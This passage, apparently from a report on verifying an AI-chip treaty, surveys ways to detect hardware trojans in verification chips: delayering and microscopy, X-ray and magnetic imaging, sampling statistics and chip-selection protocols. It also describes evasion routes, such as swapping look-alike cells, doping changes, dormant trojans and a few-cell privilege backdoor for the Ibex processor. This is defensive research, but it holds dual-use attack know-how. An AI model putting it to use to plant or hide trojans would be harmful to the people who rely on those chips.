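A trojan that activates only when it receives a secret 64-bit number can pass every electrical test, but its transistors and wires are still in the chip. A laboratory can expose them by delayering, which destroys the chip. It removes the layers one at a time, images each with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), and compares the images with the reference layout. The laboratory needs nothing from the plant except the chip, so a falsified log or a rigged tester cannot mislead it.

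### From package to images

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 publications on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual procedure. Most chips are packaged in plastic, which laboratories mainly remove with acid. Analysts often sacrifice one chip first, cutting through all its layers to learn each layer's thickness and composition.

They then strip the layers from another chip with liquid chemicals, abrasives, reactive gases or ion beams. The surface has to stay flat, or the process will expose different layers at opposite edges of the chip. They also have to stop at the right depth, because going too far damages the next layer.

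The microscope settings depend on the layer. For wiring, analysts prefer a detector that collects electrons scattered back from the material, because metal then stands out from the insulation. For transistor gates, they use one that collects electrons knocked out of the surface, which shows fine relief. Each image covers only a small part of the chip, so the microscope takes overlapping images and software stitches them into a mosaic. Other software aligns the mosaics of successive layers and traces the wires, plugs and gates as shapes.

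Every step can introduce errors. Dust hides features, and uneven polishing leaves residue in some places and wears away the circuit in others. The residue also collects electric charge, which spoils the image. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip, and they think full automation is unlikely in the near future.

The transistors lie at the bottom of the stack, so a laboratory can grind away the silicon from the back and image the standard cells without removing the wiring first. This is much quicker than full delayering, but it shows only the lowest layer.

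### Why a known layout helps

To reconstruct an unknown circuit, an analyst has to identify every gate and follow every wire from layer to layer. One missed plug can make the recovered netlist meaningless, and the analyst may be unable to locate the mistake.

An inspector with the reference layout knows what should be at every point. If a smudge causes a mismatch in one place, the inspector can look again or check the same place on another die. The inspector doesn't need to work out what the circuit does, because the two states settled that when they approved the design. Hays notes that a defensive check requires comparing only individual layers. Reconstructing a full netlist at 14 nanometres typically took about five samples in 2017, although someone had done it with one.

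The layers can also come from different dies. The laboratory could image the transistors of one die from the back and the wiring of its neighbour from the front. This works for a trojan that repeats in every die, but it could miss a trojan in only one die if the laboratory imaged that die's other layers.

### A blind test on four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best public test of this approach. It used four chips that Moos had designed during doctoral research, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A red team planted changes, and a blue team had to find them without knowing where they were.

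Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team altered the design files because nobody could alter the finished chips. The comparison works the same way whichever of the two is altered. For each chip, four changes made it look as if a working cell had replaced a filler cell, and six made it look as if one working cell had replaced another of the same size. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 per cent of the cells.

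The blue team milled each chip from the back, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and imaged the lowest layer. The vertical plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring appear there as bright dots. To find added cells, software searched for dots where the design file listed a filler cell. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another of the same type on the same chip, first using the whole image and then, if necessary, only the dots.

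| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
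| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the images were noisier. Debris or dust caused false alarms at 161 cells across the four chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum, one speck or hair on the smallest chip can hide a whole row of cells, so working in a cleanroom would help.

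False alarms would be a nuisance for a treaty but not a serious obstacle. The example chip covers 16 square millimetres and would produce about 6,000 false alarms at the 28-nanometre chip's rate. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need 100 hours.

The misses matter more. If each replaced cell had an even chance of escaping notice, a trojan that replaced ten cells would escape completely only about once in a thousand times. But the red team chose its cells at random, whereas a host state would choose those hardest to tell apart.

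The blue team imaged only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a trojan that changed only the wiring above. It also took its model of each cell type from the chip itself, so a foundry could have escaped detection by altering every copy of a cell in the same way. A treaty laboratory can avoid the second problem by taking its models from the reference layout.

A referee could also use the red team's method to test that laboratory, by secretly altering a few cells in the copy of the layout that the analysts receive and counting how many they find. The two states would learn the laboratory's miss rate on the real chip without anyone having to manufacture a trojan.

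### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues suggested that a better microscope or better software might find the missing changes. They published their images in the data set *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (2022). In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues used it to show that image quality was only part of the problem, because every library they examined contained cells that did different jobs but looked the same, or nearly the same, from the back.

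They began by making a clean model of each cell type. Software lined up 50 copies of the cell and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. It then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions:

similarity = matching dots / all dots in the two cells

Two dots match if the distance between them is within half the process's minimum feature spacing. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. In one example, 12 of 16 dots matched, giving a score of 0.75.

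Most cells were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre library. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 1, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97.

Nearly all the pairs of indistinguishable cells were logical opposites. An inverter looked like a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, looked like an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they match. At 40 nanometres, a cell that always outputs 1 looked like one that always outputs 0.

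Dorschel and colleagues also used the dot patterns to build a new detection method. The method flags a cell if its dots fit another cell type clearly better than the type named in the layout. On the original test, it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed.

| False alarms for replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
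| Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 65-nanometre result was poor because the images contained bright flaws that the software misidentified as dots. The older method compares the whole appearance of a cell and is less affected by such flaws, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. At 28 nanometres, their method took only about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of human checking.

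The method got a perfect score, but it could miss a replacement that used an indistinguishable pair of cells, which none of the planted changes happened to do. To show what a better-informed attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. Any program could then read stored keys or bypass the checks on the start-up code. The new cells connected to the existing wires in the same places, so no wire had to move.

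They never manufactured or imaged this processor. They judged the backdoor invisible because the published data set already contained images of nearly all the cells involved. This is convincing for the 28-nanometre version, which used inverters and buffers from among that library's look-alike cells, but less certain for the 65-nanometre version, where the most similar pairs of cells still differ slightly.

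This backdoor would be easy to find by other means. It has no trigger, so a tester could expose it by running an ordinary program that tries to read protected memory. Dorschel and colleagues did not build a dormant version, which would need a trigger and many more replaced cells.

### Keeping look-alikes out of the design

Designers can solve this problem by leaving both cells of each indistinguishable pair out of the design. The foundry could still substitute one of those cells from its library, but it would look different from the cell that belonged there.

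Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the 28-nanometre Ibex. They barred the design software from using nine cell types, each with eight variants, or 72 cells in all. The chip's area grew by 0.013 per cent, its power use by 0.022 per cent and its signal delays by 0.047 per cent, which are negligible increases for a verification chip.

The two states should make this check before they approve the reference layout. If they have the complete cell layouts, software can calculate the dot patterns without anyone taking a chip apart. They should also bar cells that score just below 1, since the 28-nanometre library has at least five more pairs at 0.99. Dorschel and colleagues go further and ask foundries to design new libraries in which no two cell types share a pattern.

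They use "indistinguishable" only for the published images, and other kinds of imaging might separate some of the pairs. They tested four libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres. They also assume that the attacker can only swap one library cell for another, and can't change the doping, the process settings or anything else in the masks. They write that no practical defence exists against an attacker without such limits.

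A host state comes close to being that attacker. It could design a new cell, outside the library, whose dots match those of an approved cell. Barring look-alikes from the library would not prevent this, so a treaty laboratory can't rely on images of the dots alone.

Two cells with different functions must differ somewhere in the complete layout, in the gates, the doped regions or the short wires inside the cell. The laboratory therefore needs to image those layers too, and to use voltage contrast where only the doping differs. Dorschel and colleagues warn that the lowest wiring layer might not help tell some pairs apart, such as XOR and XNOR at 90 nanometres. Comparing the masks with the reference layout would also reveal the difference, if the plant made the chips with those masks.

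### What it costs

In 2017, Hays put the cost of delayering a die 5 millimetres square, made in a 14-nanometre process, at about $200,000. Laboratories polished away the upper layers and removed the lower ones with a beam of gallium ions. Nobody appears to have published a newer price for a whole die. Scaling the 2017 figure by area gives $128,000 for the example chip, though the true cost is probably lower because a 28-nanometre chip has larger features. At $128,000 each, delayering ten dies would cost about as much as the set of masks.

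The equipment is also expensive. Steffen Becker, one of Puschner's co-authors, told the trade fair COMPAMED in an interview that a better electron microscope was a multi-million-dollar investment. He thought the procedure was worthwhile only if there was already a concrete suspicion. That may be right for a company that buys ordinary chips, but two rival states have that suspicion from the start.

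The time depends mostly on the microscope. At the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometre chip, imaging one layer of the example chip would take about 25 days. The same chip made with an older, 65-nanometre process would cover about 86 square millimetres, and one layer would take about 45 days at the rate they achieved for that process.

A 91-beam microscope, like the one ZEISS sells, could in principle image one layer of the example chip in half an hour. About 20 layers are worth imaging: the transistors, nine levels of wiring and the plugs between them. Imaging them all would take about ten hours, and most of the work would be removing the layers cleanly.

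The choice of process also affects whether outside experts can check the chip. Most of the published research that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed covers processes between 180 and 28 nanometres, and only four publications cover chips at 22 nanometres or below. Government and commercial laboratories can probably do more than they publish, but a 28-nanometre verification chip is about as advanced as outside experts could check with openly documented methods.

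Drafters should also be wary of published success rates. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of the papers with shared software or data, and succeeded for only seven. A treaty laboratory should have to show that its methods work on the verification chip itself.

### X-rays without an electron microscope

X-rays pass through a whole chip, so they can show its inner layers without anyone removing them. No lens focuses X-rays sharply enough to show the smallest features, but ptychography doesn't need such a lens. The chip moves through the beam in small steps, with each illuminated spot overlapping the last, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at every step. A computer then works out which structure would produce all those patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

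The best results come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. In 2017 a team led by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reports that the team first had to cut a pillar 11 micrometres wide out of the chip. The current record, announced in 2024, is 4 nanometres. The institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that the sample used was less than 5 micrometres across.

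A related method, laminography, can examine a flat chip without cutting a piece out. The beam strikes the chip at a slant while the chip rotates. USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) gives the angle as 61 degrees. It also quotes Anthony Levi, who helped develop the method and imagines using it to certify chips for businesses and governments. The team imaged a chip made in a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

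Laminography shows wiring very well, but it would probably miss a change in doping, which leaves the shapes on the chip unchanged. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) therefore probably goes too far in claiming that the method reveals every hardware trojan. The larger problem is speed. The sharp laminography image covered a circle 40 micrometres across and took 60 hours. At that rate, imaging the example chip would take about 87 years.

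ASNT, a society for non-destructive testing, describes a new X-ray microscope more than ten times as efficient as earlier ones. But even if laminography became ten times faster, imaging the example chip would take almost nine years. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), who include members of the record-setting team, say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They hope to make the methods faster by exploiting the flat layers that make up a chip.

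The process also damages the chip. According to the technology site HEXUS, laminography requires polishing the chip to a thickness of 20 micrometres. Aidukas and colleagues also mention radiation damage. A chip treated this way would be poorly suited to years of service in a data centre.

*BeST* (2026) describes a new way to reconstruct such images, tested on an ordinary commercial chip, a 40-nanometre microcontroller, at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg. The team thinned the chip from the back and recorded 2,116 scattering patterns from one selected region.

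Laboratories without a synchrotron can make X-rays inside an electron microscope. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, coated the back of a thinned chip with platinum and aimed the electron beam at the platinum, which gave off X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays passed through the circuit to a detector outside the vacuum chamber. Because the spot was close to the circuit and the detector was 256 millimetres away, the image was magnified about 25,000 times.

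Their chip came from a 130-nanometre process, and they had thinned it until only six circuit layers remained. They imaged an area of about 25 by 10 micrometres in just over ten hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. An older detector had needed about 240 hours for the same area. They calculate that a comparable image could have been made in two hours, but at that speed 16 square millimetres would still take almost 15 years. The resolution is also too coarse to show the example chip's finest wires, which are about 45 nanometres wide.

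### Infrared and magnetic images

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared camera can image the transistors through the back of a finished chip. This is quick and harmless if the package leaves the back of the die exposed. But infrared light has a wavelength of more than a micrometre, and with a lens in air it blurs anything smaller than about half a micrometre. An infrared image could show whether the memory blocks were the right size and in the right places, but not whether an inverter had replaced a buffer.

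Designers could make the cells easier to recognise. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to build tiny metal structures into cells so that each type looks different in near-infrared light, or to add bright features to the filler cells. A host state could get around a plain mark by changing the circuit and leaving the mark in place. Bright filler cells are more promising because an added circuit has to take their space.

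Magnetic imaging detects current instead of shapes. Ashok and colleagues placed a thin diamond on top of a working chip. The diamond contains defects that glow red under green light, and the glow changes with the magnetic field from the currents below. A camera records the field over a 4 by 4 millimetre area at once, which is the size of the example chip. Each pixel is about 6 micrometres wide, and a measurement takes one to five minutes.

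Ashok and colleagues tested the method on configurable chips (FPGAs) with their packages opened, and programmed some of them with extra circuits to imitate trojans. A neural network grouped the images without labels showing which chips were clean. It could detect trojans whose triggers made up as little as 0.5 per cent of the logic. If the same proportion held for a chip with a million cells, the smallest detectable trigger would have about 5,000 cells, far more than the 187 in the key-leak trojan that Trippel and colleagues studied. The study does not cover doping changes or analog trojans such as A2.

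### What a treaty laboratory could use

| Method | Finest detail | Area covered | What happens to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering and SEM | A few nanometres | Whole die, layer by layer | Destroyed |
| Synchrotron, cut sample | 4 nanometres | Less than 5 micrometres across | Destroyed |
| Synchrotron, laminography | 19 nanometres | 40 micrometres across in 60 hours | Thinned and irradiated |
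| Laboratory X-rays | 75–80 nanometres | 25 by 10 micrometres in 10 hours | Thinned, with some layers removed |
| Infrared | About 500 nanometres | Whole die | Unharmed if the back is exposed |
| Magnetic | About 6 micrometres | 4 by 4 millimetres in 1 to 5 minutes | Opened but still working |

Only delayering can check the whole example chip in enough detail to find a single altered gate, so it should be the laboratory's main method. Infrared and magnetic images could help the laboratory find chips that differ from the rest of their lot and take those apart, but the images alone could not show that a chip is free of trojans.

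Synchrotron imaging would be most useful for settling disputes. Suppose the laboratory reported an extra wire near the random number generator, and the host state replied that it was a scratch from polishing. A synchrotron in a neutral country could image the same region of another die with its layers still intact. A region 100 micrometres square would take about 20 days at the 2019 speed.

Hays lists trust in the delayering service as an unsolved problem. The inspecting state can solve this for itself by delayering the chips at home. But the host state then has to consider that the inspecting state might accuse it falsely, and because delayering destroys the chip, the only remaining evidence is images.

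If a trojan is in every die, the host state can repeat the examination on another die from the same wafer. A trojan in only a few dies might not be in the second one, so representatives of both states should be present whenever the laboratory opens a chip. They should each keep a copy of the raw images, along with whatever is left of the die.

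## How many chips to take apart, and which

Delayering destroys a chip, so the inspecting state has to judge the chips it keeps by the ones it took apart. The strength of that judgement depends on how many chips it takes apart and how it chooses them.

### The sample size

Suppose the host state has altered a fraction *f* of a large batch, and taking an altered chip apart exposes the change with probability *q*. A chip drawn at random exposes the tampering only if it is an altered one and the laboratory notices, which has probability *fq*. If the draws are independent, *n* chips expose it at least once with probability

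P = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

Turning this round gives the sample needed for a chosen *P*:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − fq)

The table assumes that *q* is 0.9 and that the inspecting state wants a 95 per cent chance of discovery. It uses the earlier rough estimates of $128,000 and ten hours of imaging for one example chip.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to take apart | Cost | Time on one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
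| All | 2 | $256,000 | Less than a day |
| 10% | 32 | $4.1 million | 13 days |
| 1% | 332 | $42 million | 4.5 months |
| 0.1% | 3,328 | $426 million | 3.8 years |

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors confirm the design on a small number of randomly selected chips. That is enough to detect tampering if the host state altered most of the batch, but inspectors who check only a handful would probably miss a change made to 1 per cent of the chips.

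Baker and colleagues propose speeding up the work by processing samples in parallel, at extra expense, and by scanning only certain parts of a chip, such as a known security module. Partial scanning would save the most on a large AI processor. At the same price per square millimetre, delayering an 800-square-millimetre processor would cost $6.4 million. Partial scanning would save little on the example chip, which is already little more than a security module, and it could miss a trojan, since the host state could hide one anywhere in the chip.

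### When more samples do not help

If the laboratory's method cannot detect a change, *q* is zero, and so is the chance of discovery, however many chips the laboratory opens. This would happen if the laboratory imaged only the lowest layer from the back and the host state had swapped two of the cells that Dorschel and colleagues found indistinguishable.

The formula also assumes that missing a change on one chip does not make the laboratory more likely to miss it on the next. This holds if a speck of dust hid the change, since the dust will probably be somewhere else on the next die, but not if the altered cell looks like the right one, because it will look right on every die. Puschner and colleagues found 37 of their 40 planted changes, which would suggest a *q* of about 0.9, but those were 40 different changes, so the result does not show how often a second chip would reveal a change missed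 on the first.

A better formula includes the probability *c* that the method can see the change at all:

P = c × [1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ]

If *c* is 0.9 and every chip carries the trojan, taking apart one chip gives an 81 per cent chance of discovery and two give 89 per cent, but the chance never exceeds 90 per cent, however many chips are examined. After the second chip, the money would be better spent on another imaging method. A referee could estimate *c* by planting the same change in the layout that several dies are checked against, then seeing whether the analysts missed it every time.

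### Mask sets, lots, wafers and dies

Most ways of tampering affect chips in groups, and inspectors who know the groups can choose a better sample. The table below covers the three treaty lots, which contain 75 wafers and about 300,000 dies. The random samples give a 95 per cent chance of discovery. The planned samples include two chips from every group and give a 99 per cent chance if the whole group is altered.

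| What the host state altered | Chips affected | Random sample | Planned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mask, in every copy of the die | All | 2 | 2 |
| A mask, in one of its 48 copies | About 6,200 | 159 | 96 |
| One lot | About 100,000 | 9 | 6 |
| One wafer | About 4,000 | 249 | 150 |
| One exposure on one wafer | 48 | About 20,000 | About 12,500 |
| One die | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

One sample of 150 chips can cover the first four rows. Inspectors would take two dies from each wafer, choosing them so that the sample included every position on the mask at least three times. Taking apart the sample would cost about $19 million. It would offer almost no protection against changes to single exposures or dies, such as a pattern written directly with an electron beam or a die swapped at packaging.

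Mask custody and wafer tracking can reduce the sample by letting inspectors treat more chips as a single group. If inspectors have checked the masks, escorted them to the scanner, and confirmed that each lot stayed together and was exposed with no other masks, they could sample by lot and take apart six chips instead of 150, which would save about $18 million.

Weaker evidence also reduces the number of chips that inspectors must dissect. Suppose custody and in-line imaging would catch nine out of ten attempts to alter 1 per cent of the chips. Dissection then needs only a 50 per cent chance of catching an attempt that gets past them to bring the overall chance to 95 per cent, which takes 77 chips instead of 332. This assumes that dissection and the other checks fail independently, but a host state would look for a method that defeated both.

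### One chip in a thousand

The flexHEG plan by Aarne and Petrie calls for sampling about one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With ten, the chance would be about 1 per cent. A footnote in the plan gives the correct formula but mislabels it as the probability that no altered device is sampled.

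These figures assume the tests never miss an altered device. With *q* at 0.9, the 63 per cent falls to 59. Aarne and Petrie also say thorough imaging could be limited to a random subset of the sample. If the laboratory imaged one sampled device in ten, it would have only about a 9 per cent chance of finding any of the 1,000.

For the example chip, sampling one in 1,000 means taking apart 300 chips, at a cost of about $38 million. That is twice the planned sample of 150, but a purely random sample of 300 would be slightly less likely than the planned one to catch a single altered wafer.

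### How many altered chips would matter

Nuclear inspectors start from the amount of material that would matter. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of each material, roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Dividing that quantity by the average amount in each item gives *D*, the number of items a state would have to falsify. With *N* items in total and an accepted chance β of missing them all, the sample is

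n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

In Geist's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. To divert the significant quantity of 75 kilograms, a state would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Checking five assemblies gives a 50 per cent chance of finding a dummy, which is the agency's goal for this material; its goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is 90 per cent. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, confirm that the agency judges its samples by the chance of finding at least one falsified item in such a case.

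An AI agreement would need its own significant quantity. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking rules on AI development would take many compromised devices, while smuggling a powerful model out of the monitored system might take only one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors outside monitored facilities. If each server holds eight H100s and has one verification chip, three altered verification chips could hide 24 H100s, which is over that limit.

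The draft would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many AI chips inspectors must examine to catch a forbidden training run. It finds the minimum number of chips in a run by dividing the run's total operations by the number one chip can perform in the time available. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps half that in practice, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would keep about 257 of them busy for 90 days. They would fill 33 servers, so the host state would need 33 altered verification chips.

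The next table uses the IAEA's formula, with the result divided by *q* to allow for missed changes.

| Altered chips among 300,000 | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 sample exposes one | Chips to take apart for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | About 210,000 |
| 33 | 3% | About 29,000 |
| 1,000 | 59% | About 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Nearly certain | About 100 |

Catching 33 altered chips by dissection alone would cost about $3.7 billion and destroy a tenth of the batch. The IAEA can check a fuel assembly without destroying it, which makes it practical to look for small numbers.

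The agreement can make a small number of altered chips less useful to the host state by requiring a lottery to assign chips to servers. To get 33 altered chips into a data centre with 1,000 servers, the host state would then have to alter about 3.3 per cent of all the chips, or 10,000. Taking apart 100 chips would probably reveal at least one altered chip.

This works only if the chips stay where the lottery puts them. Otherwise the host state could find its altered chips and bring their servers together. Ashok and colleagues note that a foundry need not keep track of which chips it altered, because an attack could later appear in all of them automatically. Both states should therefore record which chip belongs to which server, and inspectors should check that neither has moved. If one altered chip is enough for an attack, a lottery does not help, and the agreement should require signatures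 from two chips made by different sides.

### Drawing chips between rivals

Both states will want to be the last to examine a chip before it goes into service. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) addresses the same difficulty with instruments for inspecting nuclear warheads. The host fears that the instrument will reveal secrets, and the inspectors fear that it will give false readings.

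MacArthur and colleagues propose that both sides design the instrument together and that the host then check several copies. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use in the inspection and at least one more to take home, where they can examine it in any way they like. The spare copies stay under joint seal. The slides for their talk add that examining one copy can substitute for examining another only if the two remain identical, so somebody has to guard them all. They warn that random selection, taken to extremes, can be "cumbersome and expensive".

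*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reverses the roles. The inspectors supply several copies, and the host may take apart all but two. If the inspectors had tampered with one of 20 copies and the host chose at random, the tampered copy would be among the two left intact only 10 per cent of the time.

The random draw of verification chips to take apart should come after packaging, when the host state has finished its work and both states have a complete list of the chips' public keys. If the draw came earlier, the host state could keep the selected chips clean and alter the others. The two states can generate a random number with the coin-flip protocol described earlier and use it to shuffle the list. A state that worked out the result before revealing its part could refuse to reveal it, so the treaty should treat a refusal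 as a failed inspection.

The inspectors should take the selected chips away at once. They should repeat the signature test when they select the chips and again at the laboratory, to detect any swapped chips. The remaining chips should stay under joint seal until the results are in.

The inspecting state should also be free to pick some chips without giving a reason. It might have heard from a whistleblower, or noticed that one wafer spent too long in a machine. Keeping these chips separate from the random sample keeps the sample's statistics valid. Picking some from every batch, even without a tip, would help protect an informant.

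### Proving what the laboratory found

The cryptocurrency industry has a similar problem, because strangers want to rely on secure chips that someone else made and operates. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes published by the research organisation Flashbots, outlines a procedure. The maker registers every chip in a public record, and chips are selected for analysis using a randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers. Whistleblowers can name additional chips to analyse if they put down a deposit, which should discourage frivolous claims. After the results are published, a second random draw distributes the remaining chips among the buyers.

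To catch lazy analysts, the maker could include some deliberately altered chips and reveal which ones they were only after the analysis. According to the notes, this might create new opportunities for attack, since the maker would be producing trojans on purpose. The notes also don't specify what should happen if an analyst misses an altered chip or reports a trojan in a chip the maker didn't list as altered. Altering the analysts' copy of the layout instead, as Puschner and colleagues did, would avoid the added risk of attack.

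The workshop did not produce a finished protocol, mainly because images of a dismantled chip are hard to trust as evidence. The chip can no longer sign anything, so nobody can easily prove which chip the images show. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy supply chains, proposes that a second analyst confirm every reported trojan and recheck some of the chips that passed, but its procedure assumes an inspection method that leaves the chip intact. The essay also warns that someone could frame a manufacturer with faked images. Under a treaty, both states have the full layout, so the inspecting state would know enough to fake a convincing trojan.

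Having both states present solves much of this. The notes suggest something similar, a public analysis modelled on vote recounts. The laboratory could first remove the package and then have the bare chip sign a random number while both delegations watched. This should be possible, since Ashok and colleagues' chips still worked with their packages open. If both delegations then stayed with the chip to the end, neither could plausibly claim that the images came from a different one.

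### Dissected chips as a reference for the rest

Inspectors can use measurements from the chips they take apart to test the ones they keep, a method Agrawal and colleagues proposed in *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). The laboratory first records a few chips' power use, or another physical signal, while they run a set task. It then takes those chips apart. If they are clean, the laboratory can use statistical tests to compare every other chip's signal with their recordings.

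In simulations, the method detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. On a chip with a million cells, such a trojan would have 100 to 1,000 cells. The method might therefore detect the 187-cell key leak described earlier, but not the 25-cell privilege trojan or A2. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens of millions of transistors would require changes to the chip's design.

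The main obstacle is that clean chips differ from one another. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) warns that these differences can hide a small trojan even from someone with trusted reference chips. The A2 trojan drew at most half a microwatt in a chip that drew at least 6 milliwatts. If the power draw of clean chips varied by 5 per cent, that variation would be at least 600 times the trojan's draw.

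Self-referencing reduces this problem by comparing a chip with itself. For example, two similar circuits on one die should be fast or slow together, so a trojan that slowed only one would stand out. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology* applies self-referencing to signal delays. A host state could defeat self-referencing by altering both circuits in the same way. The planned sample of two chips from each wafer would also help, because inspectors could compare each chip with references from its own wafer.

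Recent work has not removed these limits. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) still lists manufacturing variation and noise among the weaknesses of power analysis. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) adds ageing and the cost of collecting representative measurements from genuine parts. Ageing and measurement cost are smaller problems for a treaty, because all the chips are new and the inspecting state can measure as many as it likes.

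A dormant trojan is harder to detect than an active one. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) used electromagnetic emissions to distinguish clean encryption circuits from circuits with four different trojans, without a reference chip. But those trojans were active at the time, and a host state would keep its trojans dormant during tests. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a trojan that uses power gating, which cuts the supply to an idle circuit, and showed that it could escape advanced fingerprinting while dormant.

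The laboratory can still use fingerprinting to choose which chips to open. Ashok and colleagues propose taking a magnetic image of every chip, grouping chips with similar images, and dissecting one from each group. In their tests on configurable chips, the sorting was 77 per cent accurate overall and 87 per cent for trojans with larger triggers. Across all the trojans, it missed about 37 per cent of altered cases and wrongly flagged about 1.6 per cent of clean ones.

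If those rates held for the example chip, a batch with 33 altered chips would produce about 4,800 flagged chips, of which about 21 would be altered. For a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered chip, inspectors would have to take apart roughly 700 of the flagged chips, compared with 29,000 drawn from the whole batch. The inspecting state could reject all 4,800 anyway, at little cost. But even at one minute per chip, a single magnetic microscope would need about seven months to measure the batch, and somebody would have to open and reseal every package. If the trojan were as small as A2, the flagged chips would probably be no more likely to contain it than the rest.

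Any mistake in the dissection also carries over to fingerprinting. If every chip contains a doping change that the laboratory could not see, the reference chips contain it too, and all the other chips will match them.
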